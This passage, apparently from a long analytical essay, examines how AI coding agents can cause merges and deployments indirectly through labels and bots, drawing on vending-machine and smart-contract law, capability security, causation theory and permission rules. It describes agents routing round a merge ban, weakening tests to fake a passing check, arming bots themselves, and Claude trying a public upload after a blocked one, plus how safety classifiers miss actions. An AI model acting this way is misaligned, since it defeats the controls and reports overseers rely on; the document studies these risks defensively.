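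Justice Isaacs dissented. In his view, a stocked machine is a continuous offer, and each buyer who pays completes a sale by its owner. He then relied on innocent agency, citing *R v Michael*, the case of the poisoned baby. If the law treats the act of an unsuspecting child or a trained animal as the act of whoever used them, he saw no reason to treat a machine differently. The magistrate had thought the lack of a human seller cleared Ravenscroft, but Isaacs thought it settled the case against him, because no one else could have sold the cigarettes.

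Isaacs also thought the majority's test would produce absurd results. Under that test, selling a cigarette on Sunday morning from a machine loaded on Saturday night would not be trading. If the owner refilled the machine at half past ten on Sunday and went away, a sale at six that evening would be trading. A shopkeeper could fill a shop with fifty machines and leave the doors open all Sunday. If the aim was to protect Sunday rest, buyers were disturbing it anyway by coming to the machine.

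Isaacs has the better argument on the general question of whose act a machine's sale is, and the majority hardly answered it. Their decision is easier to defend as a reading of one law with one purpose. Suppose a company bans deployments at weekends, and a trigger set up on Thursday deploys a change on Saturday. This doesn't defeat the ban's purpose if the ban exists to spare the staff from working, but it does if the ban exists because nobody is around at weekends to repair a failure. The words "no deployments at weekends" fit both purposes, so a company that wants the ban to cover triggers should say so.

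### Smart contracts and "code is law"

The principle that meeting a condition does not amount to having permission is hardest to apply when an owner has published no terms apart from the program. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out when someone meets its conditions, usually without anyone's approval.

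In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a platform that let users borrow against the value of their holdings there. He traded with himself through two accounts to build a large position that would gain value if the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, rose. He then bought MNGO heavily on other exchanges, which sharply raised the price Mango's programs used to value his position. Because the position now appeared enormously valuable, the programs let him borrow most of what other users had deposited. He said publicly that he had used the platform as designed.

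A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge, wire fraud, because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango. The platform lent automatically to anyone with enough collateral, and prosecutors could not identify borrowing rules that Eisenberg had falsely claimed to follow.

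The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno went on trial in New York in October 2025 over about $25 million they had made in roughly twelve seconds. The money came from traders whose bots placed orders just before and after other people's orders on the Ethereum blockchain to profit from the change in price. The brothers ran some of the computers that add new blocks of transactions to the chain, and they lured the bots with bait trades. A program called a relay was supposed to hide a block's contents until the computer adding it had committed to it with a digital signature. Prosecutors said the brothers sent a false signature, which made the relay reveal the contents early, and then rearranged the trades so that the bots were left holding nearly worthless tokens. The defence argued that the brothers had outplayed predatory traders without breaking any rule. The jury could not agree, and the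 judge declared a mistrial in November 2025.

People who defend such exploits often say that "code is law". The crude version is that whatever a program allows is permitted, which is the argument that failed in *Kennison*. A much stronger version is that permission depends on what the owner agreed to, and the users of a smart contract agreed to the code. A bank has customers, account terms and staff, so a judge can compare the cash machine's program with an agreement outside it, but a platform with no terms has only its code. Its builders may have left out human judgement on purpose, and its users may have come for that reason, since nobody could then refuse them a payment or change the rules after they had deposited money. Anyone could read the code before joining. If a court enforces what the builders meant to write, it gives the losing side a protection that everyone had agreed to do without.

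This argument seems right about some disputes. If the participants have made the code their whole agreement, a person who meets its conditions has permission in the same way that Moore did. But publishing the code does not prove that they agreed to this. Many depositors cannot read it, and a platform that advertises itself as a safe place to lend has described its purpose outside the code. The argument also does not work for rules that protect outsiders. Laws against market manipulation exist partly for people who trade elsewhere at a false price, and Mango's users could not waive those laws for them. Judge Subramanian did not decide that they could, because he set those counts aside on the ground that prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district.

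The two cases also differ in their inputs. Mango's programs read real prices at which people had traded, although Eisenberg had pushed them up. If the prosecutors' account is correct, a false signature is closer to the metal slug, because it imitates the commitment that the relay required. Even someone who agrees to be bound by code might reasonably object to a false signature.

### Labels, bans and weakened tests

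The idea that "code is law" applies poorly to a company's repository. The company has written down that the agent may not merge, so what the bot does can be compared with an instruction outside the code. The token's permissions determine what the agent can do inside the system, but they do not determine what the company has agreed to.

In Case 2 (intended), the bot's owner has agreed to merge labelled changes of this kind, so the agent has the owner's permission to set off the merge. The agent is in Moore's position but without the dishonesty. It is still unclear whether the owner had the authority to give that permission. If the company's management imposed the ban on merging and a single developer built the bot, the developer's agreement may not override the ban.

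Case 3 (detour) could be decided either way. *Moore* supports the agent, because a bad motive does not cancel authority the owner has given, and the terms did not exclude what Moore did. If the bot's instructions welcome clean-up changes from any account, the agent's wish to get round the ban does not alter them. *Kennison* supports the company, because forbidding the agent to merge was equivalent to closing the account, and the bot still responds only because it does not check who added the label. Which decision applies depends on whether the ban covers causing a merge or only giving the merge command.

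If the documents leave that unclear, a criminal court has to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, but a company has no such duty to its software. An agent loses nothing of its own if it has to stop and ask. So when the agent already knows about a ban and the bot's instructions don't address the matter, the company can reasonably treat the omission as a refusal.

In Case 4 (faked condition), the weakened test is like the metal slug used in place of a coin. The owner agreed to merge changes that pass a test of whether other programs still work, and the agent supplied something that produces the same green check without testing that. If a human did this in New South Wales to make money dishonestly, it would fit the extended definition of deception well, but the law on forgery less well. Forgery law covers causing a machine to respond to a false document as if it were genuine, but a document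 is false only if it misrepresents matters such as who made or authorised it, or when and how. The real test system produced the green check, so the check is probably genuine in that sense, even though it no longer shows that other programs still work.

Re-running an unreliable test until it passes is harder to classify. GitLab's documentation allows for a second attempt, and a trigger owner who leaves that option open has agreed to some re-running, much as St George had agreed to some overdrafts. It is hard to argue that the owner also agreed to a fortieth attempt by an agent that knew why the first thirty-nine had failed. But the court in *Moore* found that the bank had agreed to all 50 overdrafts, so an owner who objects to a fortieth attempt would be safer setting a limit beforehand.

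## How to work out what an agent can bring about

The courts in the cigarette box and cash machine cases started with a loss and traced how it came about. A company writing rules for an AI agent also has to work out everything that could follow from the few actions the agent is allowed to take. Computer security researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary programs, and their methods apply to merge bots with little change.

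### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it may do to things it can access directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a computer's password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file although he still lacks permission.

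An agent can have authority in this technical sense without anyone's approval. The agent in the running example has permission to push and add labels. It also has authority to delete a database column, even if nobody at the company would have agreed to that.

Just as Bob's authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as her permissions, the agent's authority depends on how the bot responds to labels. If the bot's owner rewrote it to ignore labels from the agent, every account would keep the same permissions, but the agent would lose its authority to merge. An administrator who checked only the list of tokens and permissions could not see the change.

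Security engineers have long followed a principle of least privilege, under which a program should have no more power than its job requires. Miller and Shapiro point out that this could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. The agent in the running example has little permission but far more authority than tidying up code requires.

*Robust Composition*, Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, starts from the observation that separately written programs may interfere destructively when people combine them to work together. The merge bot and the deployment pipeline, for example, both work correctly, but the column is lost because of how they are combined.

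### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the best-known case of a program using its permissions for the wrong person. It happened in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

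Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file. The compiler was allowed to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had power from two sources, its own licence and the customer's permissions, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file.

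Hardy finds it awkward to say who was to blame. The code that produced the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the licence. The "safe-update" label may have become dangerous in the same way.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. A merge bot built on this principle would merge only what the person adding the label could have merged directly.

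That would have saved the column, but it would also have removed much of the reason for having the bot. Companies build merge bots partly so that people without merge permission don't have to wait for someone who has it. Lending out a permission is therefore not a fault in itself. The bot becomes a confused deputy only when it merges a change outside what its owner agreed to, as in Case 4 (faked condition).

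An AI agent can itself be a confused deputy. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes how an agent that holds a user's credentials may pass tasks to further agents, which then act with the user's authority. Limiting each agent separately does not limit the task as a whole, because two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them. Similarly, in the repository, an agent that may only push and another that may only label can together cause the merge, though neither could alone. Anyone working out what agents can bring about should therefore start from the combined permissions of all the agents that might work on the same task.

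### An algorithm for the agent's reach

The calculation itself is simple. We list the events that the agent may cause directly. We then add every triggered effect whose conditions are all on the list, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The final list is the agent's reach. In the programming language Python, the method and the running example look like this:

```python
def reach(permitted, triggers):
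    reached = set(permitted)
    while True:
        new = {effect for conditions, effect in triggers
               if conditions <= reached} - reached
        if not new:
            return reached
        reached |= new

triggers = [
    ({"push"}, "tests pass"),
    ({"label"}, "auto-merge on"),
    ({"tests pass", "auto-merge on"}, "merge"),
    ({"merge"}, "deployment"),
    ({"deployment"}, "migration"),
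]

reach({"push", "label"}, triggers)
```

The list of triggers treats opening the pull request as part of the push, and assumes that the bot is on and that the accounts use tokens that can start workflows. The two permitted events lead to five more:

| Round | Events added | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Push, label | The agent may do both |
| 1 | Tests pass, auto-merge on | The push starts the tests, and the label starts the bot |
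| 2 | Merge | Both of its conditions are now on the list |
| 3 | Deployment | Every merge starts one |
| 4 | Migration | Every deployment runs new migrations |
| 5 | None | The calculation stops |

"Tests pass" means only that the agent can get a green check, whether by writing good code or by weakening a test. The calculation also leaves out what the agent knew or wanted, so Cases 1 to 4 all have the same reach. That is appropriate for working out what could happen, but it doesn't help in assigning blame.

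The method is most useful for comparing possible changes to the system. Without permission to label, the agent can cause only the push and the passing tests. If merging also needs a person's approval, the agent can still turn on auto-merge, but the merge, deployment and migration come off the list. For Case 5 (self-armed), we would add "bot on" as a second condition for auto-merge. The label then can't turn on auto-merge while the bot is off. But if the agent is allowed to edit the bot's settings, we add "bot on" to the list and put the merge, deployment and migration back.

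### Missing triggers and false alarms

Miller and Shapiro note that a cautious calculation of this kind can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The agent cannot cause the migration if it is not on the list, but might be able to if it is.

A conclusion that an agent cannot bring something about is reliable only if the list of triggers is complete, and companies may find it hard to make one. *GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of automated workflows that call coding agents, shows how a search can miss some triggers. In the second quarter of 2025, 73.9% of newly detected workflows called the agent through a ready-made component from its vendor. By the third quarter of 2026, the share was 42.1%, so an administrator who searched only for those components would miss more than half of the new workflows. A list can also go out of date, because a tool's behaviour may change while its name and inputs stay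 the same, as Wei and Xiong point out.

Some links between triggers are physical and don't pass through software. The standard example is a home automation rule that opens a window when the house gets too hot. A burglar can open the window without touching it or its controls by cutting the power to the air conditioning from outside. A search of the software would find no connection between the fuse box and the window.

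This example comes from *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), an early large study of trigger chains by Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues. They examined 19,323 rules, then called recipes, that users had published on IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service for connecting devices and websites. They labelled every trigger and action by who could cause it and who could see it, then flagged any recipe that let a less trusted person control a more trusted thing or that could reveal private information to a wider audience. They expressed the recipes and the analysis in Prolog, a programming language based on if-then rules.

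The analysis flagged 9,637 recipes (49.9%) as potentially unsafe, and 37.0% of recipes broke the model's rules under every possible labelling. Surbatovich and colleagues did not know which recipes each user had installed, so they made up plausible collections and looked for chains in those. Collections of 30 recipes contained between 1.2 and 1.7 chains on average, depending on how the researchers chose the recipes, and the chains were usually two recipes long. In one chain, when someone tagged the user in a Facebook photo, the first recipe saved the photo to an album on the user's phone, and the second published every new photo in that album. Anyone able to tag the user could therefore publish a picture from the user's account.

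Surbatovich and colleagues acknowledged that they had over-counted. For example, they assumed that any switched socket might control a heater or a fan, so turning it on or off could trigger a rule about temperature. When they checked 200 flagged recipes by hand, just over a third seemed harmless.

A follow-up suggests that the over-counting was much worse than that. Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, collected 732 rules from 28 people who used them. The automated analysis flagged about 57%, close to the earlier result. When the researchers considered what each rule did and how people used it, they found that just over 3% could cause harm by revealing information and 8.6% posed a serious risk of letting someone else take control. The sample was small and made up of volunteers from home-automation forums, so the exact percentages may not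 hold elsewhere, but the gap is very large. A company that treated every possible danger as a real one would probably spend most of its effort on harmless chains.

Describing triggers' conditions in more detail reduces false alarms. In *GHAgentCI*, 85% of the workflows that start from an issue or a comment restrict whose action can start them, so an analysis that ignored these restrictions would overstate what many agents can bring about. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) measured a similar effect with a program that looks for ways an outsider's text could influence an AI agent inside a workflow and cause harm. The program produced 519 reports when it took account of such restrictions and 881 when it did not. The extra detail takes little computing time, since the program needed an average of 0.054 seconds for each of 13,392 workflows.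 Most of a company's work is finding its triggers and describing their conditions correctly.

### When no algorithm can give the answer

The algorithm above always stops, because it works through a fixed list of triggers and can add each effect only once. The problem is much harder if the system can change its own rules.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) presents a general model of permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands check whether certain rights are present and, if they are, add or remove rights, rows or columns. For example, one command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. The safety question is whether a particular user or program could ever acquire a particular right.

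They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system of this kind. Such commands can imitate any computer program, so an algorithm that always predicted whether a right would spread could also predict whether any given program would ever stop. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Harrison and colleagues stress that their result leaves room for proving that a particular system is safe, or for finding an algorithm for a whole class of systems. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted that such systems are not very realistic. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on computer security, says that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described another system in the same year for which the answer can be found in time proportional to the system's size. Miller and Shapiro take the 1976 theorem to show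 that it is "depressingly easy" to design a system whose safety nobody can compute, and complain that people often misread it as saying that safety is never computable.

Even experts can make mistakes about rights that disappear. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* identifies an error in the 1976 paper's treatment of single-change systems, which it wrongly assumed could be analysed as monotonic, roughly meaning that rights only accumulate. The algorithm for the agent's reach also only adds events, so it would keep the merge on the list even where a new push cancels auto-merge, as on GitLab. This over-counting is harmless. Triggers that wait for something to be absent need more care. For example, Prow merges a change only if it has no "hold" label, so the analysis has to assume that the label may be missing, or its "no" answers would be unreliable.

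Agents that write triggers are a more practical concern. *FARM* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents build trigger-action rules by choosing from 1,724 triggers and 1,287 actions, which gives about 2.2 million possible pairs. That number is finite, so the algorithm would still stop. It might not stop if an agent could keep creating new accounts, repositories and workflows, each able to create more. A company can avoid this problem by assuming that an agent with permission to write triggers can bring about anything those triggers could do. The result will usually be a very long list of "maybes", because such an agent can cause many different things.

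### Measuring what AI agents can cause

Researchers have begun to make similar calculations for AI agents. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) covers 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Its program describes each tool by what can flow into and out of it, connects the tools in a graph, and searches for chains that become risky only in combination, within a set bound so that the search ends. But an agent has to call the tools in such a chain, whereas the merge bot in the running example acts without a call from the agent, so a search limited to the agent's tools could miss it.

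Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, start from outcomes instead. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder, and tested 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. For each outcome, they worked out the smallest groups of participants, counting the AI assistant, the user and any AI reviewer, who could bring it about together.

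When Codex had to ask for approval, 597 of the 599 outcomes were possible. It could bring about 318 of them alone and needed the user for the other 279. In full-access mode, it could bring about all 599 alone. Requiring approval therefore made almost no difference to which outcomes were possible, but it meant that a person had to take part in many of them. OpenCode has a planning mode that restricts the agent's usual way of editing files. This reduces the agent's permissions but not its authority. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes in this mode as in the ordinary one, because it could still use the command line.

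They also give each participant a score. For each outcome, a participant gets 1/d, where d is the size of the smallest group that can bring about the outcome and needs that participant. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In the approval mode, the Codex assistant scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or about 0.76. The score measures how much power a participant has before anything happens, and using it to measure responsibility afterwards would be a mistake.

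### Actual cause

We need to know which of the possible causes contributed to the result. The but-for test is a good start, but it fails when there are more causes than the result needed. Suppose a repository requires approval from two of three automated reviewers, and all three approve. The change would still have merged with only two approvals, so no single approval is a but-for cause, yet it would be odd to conclude that the approvals had nothing to do with the merge.

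The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual cause to handle such cases. Their definition uses a model in which each event depends on others through an equation. "Merge", for instance, is true if at least two reviewers approve. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the conditions for an event to be an actual cause of a result, which in simplified form are:

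- The event and the result both happened.
- We can set some other factors to chosen values so that the result depends on the event. With the event in place, the result must still follow, even if we put any of the steps between them back to what they actually were.
- The cause contains nothing unnecessary.

If one of the three reviewers had refused, each of the other two approvals would have been decisive. By changing which reviewer refuses, we can show that all three approvals were actual causes.

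The part of Halpern and Pearl's definition about intermediate steps covers cases where one potential cause produces the outcome before another can. Suppose two bots respond to the same label, and the faster one merges the change before the slower one tries. The faster bot is not a but-for cause, because the slower bot would have merged the change a minute later. Under the definition, the faster bot still caused the merge, and the slower one did not because it never tried to merge. The model has to include the two attempts as separate events to get this answer. If it included only "bot on" and "merge", both bots would count as causes.

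Halpern and Pearl's definition treats a free human choice like any other event. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from Hart and Honoré in which one person drops a lit cigarette near a forest, and another deliberately pours oil on the dying fire. For Hart and Honoré, only the second person caused the forest to burn. Under the definition, the first person is also a cause if the second would not have started a fire from nothing. Similarly, if a reviewer knowingly approves a harmful migration, the approval might relieve the agent of legal responsibility, but the agent's push would still be an actual cause.

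### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern extend the definition to give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes to the facts needed to make that cause decisive. An event that was not a cause scores 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters on the winning side scores 1.

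In the running example, the merge needed passing tests, the label and an armed bot. The merge would not have happened if any one of them had been missing, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of the blame. The agent's score of 1 for adding the label does not reduce the bot owner's score for arming the bot.

If approval from two of three automated reviewers is enough and all three approve, one of them would have to change its decision before either of the other two approvals became decisive, so each reviewer scores 1/2. If only two had approved, each would have scored 1. More generally, if n reviewers approve and q approvals are enough, each of the n reviewers scores 1/(n − q + 1).

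This makes it easy for a company to lower the scores. If any one of three reviewers can approve a merge and all three approve, each scores only 1/3, although none of them acted any better than a sole reviewer would have. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American injury law often does not reduce a wrongdoer's responsibility just because somebody else also caused the harm. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, and it seems more accurate.

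Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility can give the opposite result to the measure of power in *AuthorityLens*. Suppose a merge needs both an agent's change and a reviewer's approval. Chen and colleagues would give each participant 1/2 for that outcome, because neither can bring it about alone. If the merge goes ahead, Chockler and Halpern would give each 1, because either could have prevented it. Now suppose two agents can each arm the merge alone and both do. Each scores 1 for power but only 1/2 for responsibility. Requiring an approval therefore reduces an agent's power, but if the approval is given, it doesn't reduce the agent's responsibility.

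The choice of model also affects the score. In the two-bot example, the faster bot scores 1 if we may imagine the slower one failing to merge for no reason. If we rule that out as unrealistic, we have to imagine the slower bot switched off, which counts as one change, and the faster bot scores 1/2. Someone has to decide which imagined changes are reasonable, and people with a stake in the result may disagree.

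### Degrees of blame

Responsibility in this sense depends on what happened, regardless of what anyone believed. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the agent's average responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a blame of 1/10.

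Suppose our agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the bot is armed, perhaps because many repositories have such a bot. It is sure that the tests will pass and that nothing else would merge the change. If the bot is armed, the label is decisive and scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The agent's blame for the merge is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If the agent had read the bot's instructions and put the chance at 95 per cent, its blame would be 0.95.

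This separates Case 1 (unaware) from Case 2 (intended), although the events and the responsibility scores are the same in both. Blame for the merge is low in Case 1 and high in Case 2. The blame score is 0 in a pure version of Case 1, where it never occurs to the agent that a label could start anything.

The score also depends on which result we ask about. Suppose the agent in Case 2 thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that any program still uses the column, and that this does not depend on whether the bot is armed. Its blame for the merge is 0.95, but its blame for the billing failure is 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.02. That seems right for an agent that meant to cause a merge and made an honest mistake about the column.

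We can apply the same formula to the bot's owner. Suppose the owner expects agents to label 200 changes a year, and thinks each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmful and passing the tests. The chance that at least one harmful change merges is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. Since no labelled change would merge automatically without the bot, the owner's blame for at least one such merge is about 0.87. An owner who had made this estimate could be much more to blame than an unaware agent, even though each label looked safe on its own.

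These numbers are only as accurate as the estimates they are based on. An investigator may be able to tell from the agent's records whether it gave a merge a 20 or a 95 per cent chance, but could hardly tell 20 per cent from 30.

The formula also leaves out the agent's intentions and the other actions available to it. Chockler and Halpern deliberately omitted these, but both matter for moral judgement. An agent in Case 3 (detour) that is 95 per cent sure of the merge gets the same blame score as an agent in Case 2, although it added the label to get round a ban. The agent in Case 3 could also have stopped and asked, but its score would be the same without that option.

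The formula also does not include a duty to find out. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The blame is 0 if it is calculated from what the doctor believed. If the danger is well documented, though, a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high when calculated from what the doctor would then have believed. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so someone has to choose between them. If a company always used the agent's actual beliefs, it could lower the agent's blame by keeping the bot's documentation from the agent. If the agent could have read the bot's settings in the repository before adding the label, it seems fairer to use the 95 per cent that it would have believed after reading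 them.

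## Which triggered actions should need permission

After the column is gone, an investigator can work out what the agent believed and what it should have found out. A permission rule has to work earlier, when the agent is about to add a label and nobody knows whether billing will fail. The company in the running example could adopt any of four rules:

- Equality rule: the agent needs permission for any effect that it would need permission to cause directly.
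- Boundary rule: the company checks only the agent's direct actions and leaves whatever follows to the trigger owners.
- Knowledge rule: the agent needs permission for effects it foresaw and for effects it should have looked for.
- Design rule: nothing the agent does fires a trigger until a human releases it.

The table applies each rule to the merge. As before, the agent may push and label but may not merge or deploy.

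| Case | Equality rule | Boundary rule | Knowledge rule | Design rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaware) | Needs permission, though the agent has no reason to ask | Goes ahead | Needs permission only if the agent should have looked up the label | Waits for a human |
| 2 (intended) | Needs permission, which the bot's owner may have given in advance | Goes ahead | Same as equality | Waits for a human |
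| 3 (detour) | Needs permission | Goes ahead | Needs permission | Waits for a human |
| 4 (faked condition) | Needs permission, and the owner's advance agreement does not cover it | Goes ahead if the agent may edit tests | Needs permission | Waits, but the human may trust the false pass |
| 5 (self-armed) | Needs permission | Stops only if the agent may not change the bot's settings | Needs permission | Waits, unless the agent can also switch off the wait |

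The equality and knowledge rules give different results only in Case 1. The boundary rule stops the merge only when a direct action leading to it is itself off limits.

### The equality rule

A company bans its agents from merging code because a bad merge can harm customers, and the harm is the same when a bot does the merging. If the ban covered only direct merges, a blocked agent would have a reason to try another route. Anthropic describes a similar case among its own staff. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude Code's classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

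One of Claude Code's default rules is stricter than equality. Its classifier blocks any commit or push of code that would send secrets out of the repository when run, whether or not the push starts a pipeline. The user can lift the block only by naming what the code will do, so approving "the push" is not enough. By the same principle, the user in the running example would have to approve deleting the column, not just approve the label.

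Equality would also require permission for harmless effects, which Cobb and colleagues found to be far more common than harmful ones in home automation. An agent that asked about each one would be close to useless.

However, permission can come in advance and cover a whole class of changes. The bot's owner could write that agents may use the label for changes to comments and documentation, and those merges would need no further approval. This makes the rule workable in Case 2, as long as whoever gives the permission has authority over the deployment as well as the merge.

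Equality also requires the reviewer to know about the trigger. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier sees the user's messages, most of the agent's commands and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. It does not see the results of those commands. If the agent reads the bot's settings and learns that the label leads to a merge, the classifier still has no information about it. The company has to supply that information, and the settings in Anthropic's configuration guide would allow something like this:

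```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "environment": [
      "$defaults",
      "CI/CD deploy targets: the label safe-update merges a pull request, and every merge to main deploys and runs new migrations"
    ],
    "soft_deny": [
      "$defaults",
      "Adding the label safe-update to a pull request that contains a migration"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first entry describes the label's effect for the classifier. The second blocks the label on migrations, unless the user asks for that exact action or another setting makes an exception. A general request does not lift the block. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting the repository's history, so "clear out the unused code" should not authorise a deployment either. A developer's own exceptions can override a company's "soft_deny" entries, so a company that wants no exceptions must use the stricter "hard_deny" list.

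### How well reviewers catch harmful actions

Equality, knowledge and design all rely on a reviewer at some point. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for many Claude Code subscribers and published its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The paper describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through an outside research firm. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

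Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, so the testers would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. As the programmer Simon Willison points out, the classifier still let 11% through.

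Human review also got worse with repetition. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The experiment probably understates what careful people can do. The testers had no stake in the code, and an engineer responsible for a production database would presumably read more closely. Anthropic also makes the product that did better. Its figures from ordinary use support the experiment's result, though some are weaker evidence than they seem. Users now approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier, but most prompts concern safe commands that users should approve, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

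A comparison of real sessions is more useful. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Deleting rows from a production database, which is close to the loss in the running example, counted as 7. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had generally chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

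The experiment's main limitation for triggers is that the danger was visible in the prompt. A prompt to add the label "safe-update" looks harmless. Unless the prompt also mentions the merge and the migration, a human would probably miss the danger even more often than the testers did, and so would a classifier without the entries above.

An earlier test by Anthropic is closer to the running example because it used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the commit history. It could easily make the same mistake with a request to remove unused code.

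In that test, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Suppose an agent adds 200 labels a year and two of them would lead to harm. At the testers' rate, people answering permission prompts would catch 0.27 of the two on average. A classifier that caught 83% would stop about 1.7 and wrongly block fewer than one of the 198 safe changes. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the classifier has information about what each label does.

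### The boundary rule

The boundary rule is much easier to enforce. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the program applies the permission rules, whereas instructions to the model only affect what it tries to do. Similarly, a token either allows merging or does not. A company still has to describe the action carefully. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands beginning "git push" will miss a push with an option between the two words.

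The rule is also fair to whoever configured the agent, because a colleague's new bot does not change what the agent needs permission for. The colleague has to decide whose labels the bot should accept. They are usually best placed to do this because they know what the bot does, and one line excluding migrations would protect the database from every agent and human.

This works only if trigger owners add checks. Figures from the research firm Amplifying suggest that many changes by agents merge without one. Its *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 agent-written pull requests that merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026, in public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users). Of these pull requests, 102 (44.3%) had no human reviewer.

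Someone may still have looked at the 102 changes. Amplifying counts a reviewer only if the person is not the pull request's author and reviewed it on GitHub. A developer who runs an agent under their own account is the author, so their reading of the code does not count. The sample also leaves out private repositories, where most companies keep their products, and has no information on how many of the unreviewed changes caused problems. The six agents average fewer than 40 pull requests each, so differences between them may be partly due to chance.

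Even so, a company cannot assume that a human will check what its agent does before it affects production. Many existing triggers date from before the company had agents, when "anyone who can add a label" meant a few dozen colleagues. The usual defence of the boundary rule is that owners will add checks once they know nobody else is responsible for doing so, but that may be true only of new triggers. Under the boundary rule, somebody therefore has to tell owners each time an agent gets a new permission.

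The rule also handles Case 3 badly. The company has told the agent not to merge, and the agent deliberately causes a merge, yet under the rule it has done nothing that needed permission. The rule suits effects that an owner would accept from anybody, such as a test run, but it is much harder to defend for changes to production.

### The knowledge rule

An agent can only ask about effects that it has some information about. The knowledge rule allows for this, so it avoids the odd result in Case 1, where equality requires the agent to get permission for something it has no reason to suspect. It also matches how we treat people: if an employee attached a sorting label and a hidden program then carried out the deployment, we would not say that the employee had deployed without permission.

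One objection is that the rule rewards ignorance, as a blame score based only on the agent's actual beliefs would. The rule is also hard for an outside reviewer to apply. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier therefore cannot tell Case 1 from Case 2, because the command is the same in both and they differ only in text it does not receive.

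The words "should have looked for" answer part of this objection, if the company makes them specific. Before adding a label for the first time, for example, the agent could have to search the repository's automation files for the label's name:

```bash
grep -rn "safe-update" .github/
```

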